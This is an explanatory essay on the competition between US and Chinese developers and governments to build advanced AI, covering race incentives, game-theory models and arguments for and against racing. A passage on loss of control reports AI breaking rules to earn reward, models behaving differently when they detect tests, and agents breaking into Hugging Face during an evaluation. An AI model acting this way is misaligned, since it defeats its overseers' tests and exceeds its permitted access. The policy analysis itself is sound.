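# The race to build advanced AI first: incentives to rush, coercion of rivals, and proposals for restraint

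## What the race is, and why being first seems to matter

The race to build advanced AI is the competition to develop the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. The competitors are a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and the governments of the United States and China. Racing here means developing AI as fast as possible to beat a rival, and skipping precautions one would otherwise take. A company is racing if it skips a test because of a rival's progress, but not if it skips the test because its managers are careless, or if it moves quickly because its work is going well.

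People disagree about where the finish line is. Much of the industry sees it as the next product release. Those who worry most see it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work as well as a competent human, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race to AGI took hold in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. President Trump has since announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

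### Who is competing, and who is ahead

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable models of their time. In the United States, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI close behind. Their main Chinese challengers are Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run.

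The lead among the American companies is small and changes hands often. Artificial Analysis (2026) is a firm that runs the major models through a common set of tests. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led its ranking with a score of 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Three weeks later, Google's fourth release in seven weeks scored 61 but ranked only third, behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

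How far Chinese developers trail depends a good deal on the measure. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of the American advantage. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in October at around 3%, and Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's annual AI Index, gave 2.7%. Percentages of this kind need care. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reported scores from Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. In the week to November 22, the top model had 1,527 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd with 1,488. The gap is 2.6% of the leader's score, but that percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. Under the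 usual rating formula, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

Harder tests show a wider gap between the leading models and the best open-weight ones. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more questions that it keeps private, and the leader's margin over the best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46) grew from 3 points to 12. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

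Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the American institute, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. The Decoder reports that the British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Together, these estimates suggest a gap of four to eight months, probably nearer eight on difficult work. They cover only released models, not any that developers in either country have kept private.

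The two governments compete partly by speeding up their own side and partly by slowing the other. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in third countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Both measures seem to be slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say that Z.AI's next flagship model missed its November release date and may not come out until 2027, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. China's response includes more ingenious distillation. AsiaOne's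 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents that describe it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as tools. This split complicates talk of a fixed lead, because the larger the second part is, the more China's speed depends on that of the United States, and the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

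### What the first to arrive is supposed to win

Of the possible rewards for being first, the commercial one is the least speculative. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Investors' money buys the chips for the next model, so a company that falls behind risks losing the means to catch up. Martin points out that this pressure discourages caution even among executives who sincerely want to slow down. Still, second place in a market can pay well. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in users' votes and cost 40% less, and plenty of buyers will choose a cheaper model that isn't the best.

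Being first could also bring a military advantage. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back, and Rendall and colleagues review the worry that very advanced AI could remove that ability, either by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences good enough to stop every missile. Others fear new biological weapons, or cyberattacks that compromise an army before it knows it is at war. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, thinks countermeasures to such schemes would work even against superintelligence.

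Another prize is the chance to set the rules, though it is the hardest to define. Whoever has the best systems decides who may use them, on what terms, and what the systems will refuse to do. The US licensing rule is a small current example, since it works only because the most sought-after chips are American.

A large enough lead in AI would let its holder set the rules and overrule all rivals, including by force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whether one project gains it depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next project, compared with how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, a rival some months behind will probably not have begun it when the leader finishes, so the leader will have no competitor. If it takes decades, several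 projects will be going through it at the same time and none will dominate. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. This last case is the one that matters with the present lag at four to eight months, and the evidence on whether a lead would be decisive is contested.

### Why a small lead might grow

The reason to expect AI to advance quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so each advance speeds up the next. Martin describes this as models building their successors without relying on human adjustments. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could also run through hardware, with AI designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them.

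A made-up example shows how the loop affects a lead. Suppose two developers are on the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose better AI speeds up the research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then six, then three, and so on.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader ÷ follower |
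|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as the follower to almost nine times as capable. The doubling time can't keep halving in reality, because capability would become infinite at month 24. The argument therefore depends on how far the process runs before something stops it, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and distillation is a good reason to doubt that.

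### Two games

Even if arriving first is worth a great deal, whether everyone must race depends on which of two simple game theory models applies. In both, developers A and B each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. Higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
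|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice.

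The trouble comes from an externality, a harm that one party's action does to others and that the party therefore ignores. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by switching to racing, and B loses 2. Real externalities affect more people, because most of those a catastrophe would hurt have no stake in either developer.

In the assurance game only one thing changes. Joint restraint is now worth more to each side than racing alone:

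| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to hold back if B does, but still wants to race if B races. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Then holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is worth more when *p* is above one half.

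The two games therefore need different remedies. In the assurance game, each side will hold back if it is confident that the other is doing so, and inspections or open records could provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, such confidence does not help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, and with the numbers above, any penalty for racing greater than 1 is enough. A government can impose such a penalty on companies within its borders, but no higher authority can impose one on the United States and China.

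Martin calls the companies' situation "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but his explanation, that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, strictly describes an assurance game. Which game the competitors are in depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is to themselves. If we add to the prisoner's dilemma a chance *d* that any racing ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *d*). Once *d* exceeds one quarter, this is less than the 3 each side gets if both hold back, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but in general, people who fear losing control of AI will see a problem of trust where others see a problem of enforcement. This change in the game requires both sides to share the fear. If only A thinks the danger is that high, B races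 regardless, and A's best reply is to race too.

### Three races under one name

Public argument often confuses different kinds of race. Companies compete in a market for customers, capital and staff, where a loser can recover with its next model. States may be in an arms race, where strength relative to an adversary matters most and a loss could be permanent. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), describes the United States and China as racing even while they voice concern about the risks, although Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Executives have reason to blur the market race with the arms race, since they can ask for lighter regulation on the grounds that their company is defending the nation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures that "accelerate American innovation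 and slow geopolitical rivals", which would help Meta in the market whether or not they made the country safer.

In the race between safety work and capability, researchers are trying to learn how to control very capable systems before someone builds them. Unlike the market race and the arms race, it would exist even if there were only one developer in the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes competitive pressure as a risk amplifier, something that makes every other danger from AI more likely and more severe, because it pushes developers to deploy before they have tested enough. On that view, a country could win both the market race and the arms race by building systems before anyone knows how to control them. Fear of that outcome led the heads of the main American companies to call for a slowdown in September 2026.

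Five positions on the race have serious defenders: win it, refuse to take part, slow down together, deter rivals by threatening to sabotage them, or use a lead to stop every other project. Their defenders disagree about whether competition lowers safety, whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, whether rivals can hold back together, and whether coercion or violence could be justified to win the race or end it.

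## The case for winning the race

Most people who want to win the race accept that it is dangerous. They think that somebody will build very advanced AI, that it matters enormously who does, and that the safest course is therefore to build it first, with time to spare. Governments apply this argument to countries, saying that a democracy must build it before an authoritarian rival does. Some developers apply it to companies, saying that if the technology is coming anyway, careful people should be at the front.

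### Why a democracy should arrive first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the national argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins with military power. A country that falls behind in one or two weapons can usually make up for it with strength elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be different because it would speed up research on every weapon at once. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead in the Gulf War of 1991, when its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If billions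 of automated researchers could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be enough if AI improves very quickly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a similar view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. These are guesses about weapons nobody has built, and Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down.

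Aschenbrenner argues that an authoritarian winner would be much worse than a democratic one because dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse their orders. Robots would not refuse, so a dictator with superintelligence could rule without fear of a coup or a revolt, perhaps permanently. Aschenbrenner wants to preserve societies in which people can argue, experiment and correct their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his case doesn't depend on democracies having better ones.

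Aschenbrenner also warned against assuming that China was too far behind to matter. He expected it to make good enough chips and to build power stations faster than the United States, since in the previous decade it had added about as much generating capacity as America has in total. He also expected it to steal whatever else it needed from poorly guarded American labs. If China stole an AI system that could do AI research, it could start its own recursive self-improvement, possibly with less caution.

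He considers a treaty "fanciful" because governments that fear superintelligence will also see what they could gain by having it first. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a permanent advantage in months. He therefore wants the United States to build a clear lead and only then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

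The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar conclusion. The AGI program was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The program would give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear government contracts and give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer addressed who should own such a system and left open whether anyone could control it.

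The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares the race for "global dominance" in AI to the space race, but the prize it describes is largely commercial. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits, so the United States should get its allies to build on American chips and models. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the labs, while the White House wants to encourage open-weight models because they could become global standards. Publishing these models makes sense if the goal is market share, but it gives away part of the lead in a race to superintelligence because Chinese developers can download them too.

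The administration held to its position in the autumn of 2026. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also expected winning to help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing the American edge. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration had agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump then refused to go further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI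 safety* (2026).

None of these statements includes a plan for using the lead. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead, and Aschenbrenner wants it to be ahead so that it has time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

### Why a careful developer should lead

Anthropic was founded on the developers' version of the argument, which Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He joined the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medicine, but soon began to wonder whether anyone should work on it at all. He came to believe that the chance of disaster depends on the builders, rather than being fixed. They can change it through the safeguards they add, how closely they inspect a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If many companies can build powerful AI, a careful one that stays out leaves the careless ones in place. Anthropic's founders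 concluded that the world would be safer with their company in it.

They hoped to make other companies safer too, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can use Anthropic's risk analyses to judge the whole industry. Competition for staff adds some pressure. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

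Amodei insists that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The national argument depends on which country builds advanced AI first, while his depends on how much influence a careful company has along the way. He grants in a footnote that a company in second or third place can have some influence, but he thinks the leader has more. Each advance by the leader also gives its rivals something new to catch up with, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

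The pressure to match Anthropic's safety practices probably works best when those practices cost little. A company that loses recruits because it has no published safety policy can write one in a few weeks. The same company might accept losing recruits if keeping up with Anthropic meant delaying a profitable model for six months.

Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, which he sees as continuing the strategy. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

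### The shared reasoning

The national and corporate arguments have the same structure:

1. Somebody will build very advanced AI whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. Whoever is ahead can spend part of the lead on safety.
4. Trying to win does not itself make disaster much more likely.

So we should try to win.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the technology is not inevitable, people who race to build it may create the danger they hope to manage. If a leader can't give up any of its lead to work more safely, a careful competitor will have to take the same risks as a careless one, and its victory will make the world no safer from accidents, though the victor's politics would still matter.

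The claim that trying to win adds little danger is the least secure part of the argument, and even the argument's supporters give reasons to doubt it. Aschenbrenner warns that in a close race each side would drop its precautions for fear of the other, and Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring that contest about. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who held that governments failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. Aschenbrenner's own forecast lends this some support. He expected the breakthroughs and vast investments that alerted the American government to alert the Chinese government too, and China would be unlikely to miss an American AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

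An example with invented numbers shows how much danger racing can add before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a careful developer wins and 20% if a careless one does, and that racing raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Racing then lowers the overall chance of disaster from 16% to 14%. But if the race also makes every developer hastier, and that adds more than two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, disaster becomes more likely than if the careful developer had not raced.

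People who think an authoritarian victory would itself be a catastrophe will accept more added risk from racing than others will, because racing also improves the chance of avoiding that outcome. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how bad losing would be.

### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might need to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion (his term for very rapid recursive self-improvement) or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

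Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead, meaning that its rival will need nine months to reach the developer's present level. If the developer stops improving its models and works only on safety, the rival will catch up in nine months. If the developer instead puts half its effort into safety and advances at half speed, the rival will gain half a month every month and catch up in 18 months. Either way, the developer can do the equivalent of nine months of full-time safety work before it loses its lead. If it wants to finish three months ahead, it can do the equivalent of six months of that work.

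This assumes the rival keeps a steady pace. If the rival's own AI doubles the speed of its research, the rival will arrive in four and a half months, but if the rival depends on distillation, the lead will last longer.

The developer also has to know how large its lead is. Suppose it believes it is nine months ahead and plans a six-month pause:

| True lead at the start | Position after a six-month pause |
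|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level |
| 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | 4 months behind |

If the developer's true lead is four months, its rival catches up when the developer has done two thirds of its safety work. If the developer notices, it must either finish the work and come second or abandon the rest and race. If it doesn't notice, it loses the lead to the rival it set out to beat. Publishing what it learned would make that loss less harmful, provided the rival was willing to use it.

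A prudent developer should therefore plan for the smallest lead it might plausibly have, which is difficult to estimate when rivals keep their best models private. *How did Leopold do*, a forum post that grades Aschenbrenner's predictions, marks him wrong for expecting open models to fade, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the frontier. Readers disputed that verdict, but the estimates still put China's released models four to eight months behind. That is much closer to two months, which Aschenbrenner thought would leave "no margin at all for safety," than to the lead of about two years that he considered healthy.

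Several American companies share most of that lead. The most careful of them may have very little lead of its own, because an American developer that paused alone for six months would lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The United States can use its lead to slow down only if all its main developers do so together, which would take either a government order or an agreement among them. The September 2026 accord does not set a pace for them.

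### Chips, secrets and public money

Supporters of winning the race want above all to keep advanced chips from China. The Commission proposed more staff for the office that enforces export controls, and a task force reporting to the national security adviser. The White House wants to close gaps in the rules on chip-making equipment. Amodei, who credits export controls with much of the American lead, wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and manufacturing tools among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, which include a ban on using AI for repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

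They also want better protection against theft, because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model behind it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American labs might leak their key discoveries within 12 to 24 months unless they drastically tightened security. Amodei would require developers to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to hire people to try to break in.

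The remaining proposals concern money and electricity. Besides the Commission's contracts, the government wants a larger power grid. Its online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its own. Aschenbrenner wants the largest computing clusters to be in the United States rather than in dictatorships that offer easy money.

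Some of these measures fit the claim that trying to win adds little danger better than others. Chip controls and better security lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, so the leader gains time without having to hurry. Public investment lengthens it by speeding up the leader, which brings the dangerous period closer for everyone. Someone who wanted a lead mainly to have time for safety work would therefore focus mostly on chips and security. Even these measures can provoke a response, since a country cut off from foreign chips has more reason to make its own.

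### The careful competitor

A weakness of the argument is that every competitor can use it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in their legal dispute, that AI was probably going to happen anyway and that someone other than Google should do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Each time, people who were worried about the race added another competitor to it. Chinese officials who distrust the United States can use the same argument to say that China should build advanced AI first.

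Aschenbrenner replies that he trusts institutions rather than anyone's good character, because democracies have ways of discovering and correcting their mistakes that dictatorships mostly lack. But he also expects superintelligence to give its holders the power to crush all opposition, and he can only hope that they resist the temptation to use it. Amodei worries about this as well. He does not think AI will be safe if left entirely to either companies or governments, so he proposes limits on what American authorities may do with it, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing. He also wants outsiders to test developers' models, on a compulsory basis, and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, including Anthropic's.

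This is a better answer than a claim to be more responsible than others, because nobody has to take the company's word for it. But the case for a careful leader then depends on checks that are still mostly proposals. Until they exist, a company's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence that it is careful, since a reckless company may be just as confident.

Supporters also have to explain why leaders so rarely use their leads to slow down. A leader can nearly always find a reason to put it off: the lead may be smaller than it looks, the next model may be more dangerous, or investors may object. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His evidence is a link to his own post on X, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of what it has given up.

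Aschenbrenner cites the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that the United States used its lead to create a system in which other countries received help with peaceful nuclear power and agreed not to build bombs. The dates do not fit this account very well. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and the United States went on building bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union, which had caught up by then.

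## The case for refusing to race

Supporters of racing think winning is worth the added danger. Their critics reply that the danger is too great even for the winner, so a country that cares only about its own security should still decline to race. That country can still compete in chips and ordinary software and guard its labs, while taking as long as it needs with the most capable systems.

### Granting the racers their premises

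The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

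Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four but argue that racing would still be a mistake, because its supporters undercount the ways it can go wrong. Most supporters worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't act as its designers intend, and hope that research will fix it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other possible catastrophes. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war to stop another country from becoming dangerous later. Rapid disruptions could pile up until institutions collapse. Or people could hand decisions over to AI bit by bit, each time for sound competitive reasons, until nobody is in charge. Alignment research doesn't solve any of these problems, because they require laws, treaties and new institutions, and legislatures don't work faster just because AI does.

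Supporters of racing also say that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Developers then reach each new level of capability knowing less than they could have.

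Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. A test can show a developer that it is about to build something it can't control, but the result is useful only if the developer can then stop. The leader Aschenbrenner describes can stop for as long as it has months to spare, but no developer has months to spare in a close race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the assumption that the winner would dominate. An AI at level 30 on some capability scale might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner may need a very large lead. Large leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal models. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined state. Recursive self-improvement might open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a state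 that lost control of its AI could not use its lead.

They illustrate the argument with invented payoffs for a country and its rival. Put together, the country's payoffs change like this:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
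| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes. The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game in the bottom row, the only one where joint restraint beats racing alone. The conclusion therefore depends on both the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, and the dangers of racing.

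In every row, a country whose rival races does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. Anyone who defends refusing even then would have to argue that a second racer adds a lot of risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing is 10% if only the rival races, and the country has an even chance of winning if it races but is sure to lose if it doesn't. If life under the rival's dominance is worth 80% as much as winning, the country should refuse if its own entry would push the risk above 20%. If that life is worth half as much as winning, the threshold is 40%, and if it is worth a tenth as much, 84%. Refusing unconditionally therefore makes sense for people who are much more worried about the dangers of the race than about the rival's dominance.

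### Overtaken, at war, or out of control

In their 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, the same two philosophers sort the dangers by what could happen to the country that races. The most obvious danger is that it could lose. They point out that a race has at most one winner and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They doubt that China is racing now, but it might feel compelled to start if Americans insist that a race is on. The United States would then face a faster competitor than it does today.

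A race could also lead to war. Armed forces would adopt AI hastily, leaving commanders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A rival's AI is much harder to assess than its planes or missiles, so two countries could each go to war believing they would win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over even without a race.

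Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on a rival's AI program might fail, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

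Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI could end with both sides losing control to the AI. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, which tells them little about why it does it. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and current models can often detect when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues give examples of AI knowingly breaking rules to earn a reward, including agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. This evidence suggests that developers who are short of time will miss problems, though it doesn't show that superintelligence would escape control.

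In a race, the least cautious party may decide the outcome for everyone. This is a reason to fear a race, but it also limits what a single country can achieve by staying out. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a bomb.

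They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### The Manhattan Trap

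Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. In their view, a race to superintelligence makes sense only if two assumptions hold. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, including over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are rational, care above all about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. If both assumptions are true, a race threatens the country that enters it in three ways.

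**War.** A rival that understood the stakes would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but electricity use and supply chains would reveal a project that size, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

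**Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst AI to lose control of. It would probably also be among the hardest to control, because a country would likely need extremely fast progress to get that far ahead, leaving little time to develop safeguards.

If the United States won the race, the few people in charge of its advanced AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. That would make a coup much easier, so winning could destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

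The argument weakens if only some of its assumptions hold. If AI brings large but gradual military gains, so that rivals can roughly keep up, the motive for a preventive attack and the reason to treat superintelligence as a finish line both mostly disappear. But a government may still gain by hurrying to get a modest military edge, and a company by hurrying to win customers. The trap is about states seeking dominance, and it barely applies to a company trying to release its next model before a competitor does. Loss of control remains a danger in this case, since an AI could do enormous harm without being able to beat every army.

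Katzke and Futerman say the motive for racing disappears if advanced AI would give a decisive advantage but the rival doesn't believe it would. That conclusion seems hasty, because a government might hurry to finish before its rival recognized the advantage. It would face less risk of attack, but just as much risk of losing control of the AI.

The argument about democracy also does not fit well with the assumption that states care mainly about survival. It gives American voters a strong reason to oppose a race, but a president who wanted more power might still favor one, and China's government has no democratic checks to lose.

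If both assumptions hold, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. With the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, the threshold is 33%. Both sets of numbers are made up, but they show why inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect, provided the dangers are as bad as Katzke and Futerman believe.

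They also describe a state that would race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build it and accept the 10% risk. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

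### Talking a race into existence

The outcome of an assurance game depends on what each side expects the other to do, so talk of a race can do harm by itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and wanted people to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

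Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how talk of an AI race could help cause one. When one country announces that it must win, the other may conclude that mutual restraint is impossible, even if both would prefer it. The second country then speeds up, which seems to confirm that the first was right. Companies also use such talk in their lobbying, as when OpenAI argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America in its race with China. It is harder to show that this talk has changed how fast any government develops AI, and a rival that really is racing won't stop just because others avoid talking about it.

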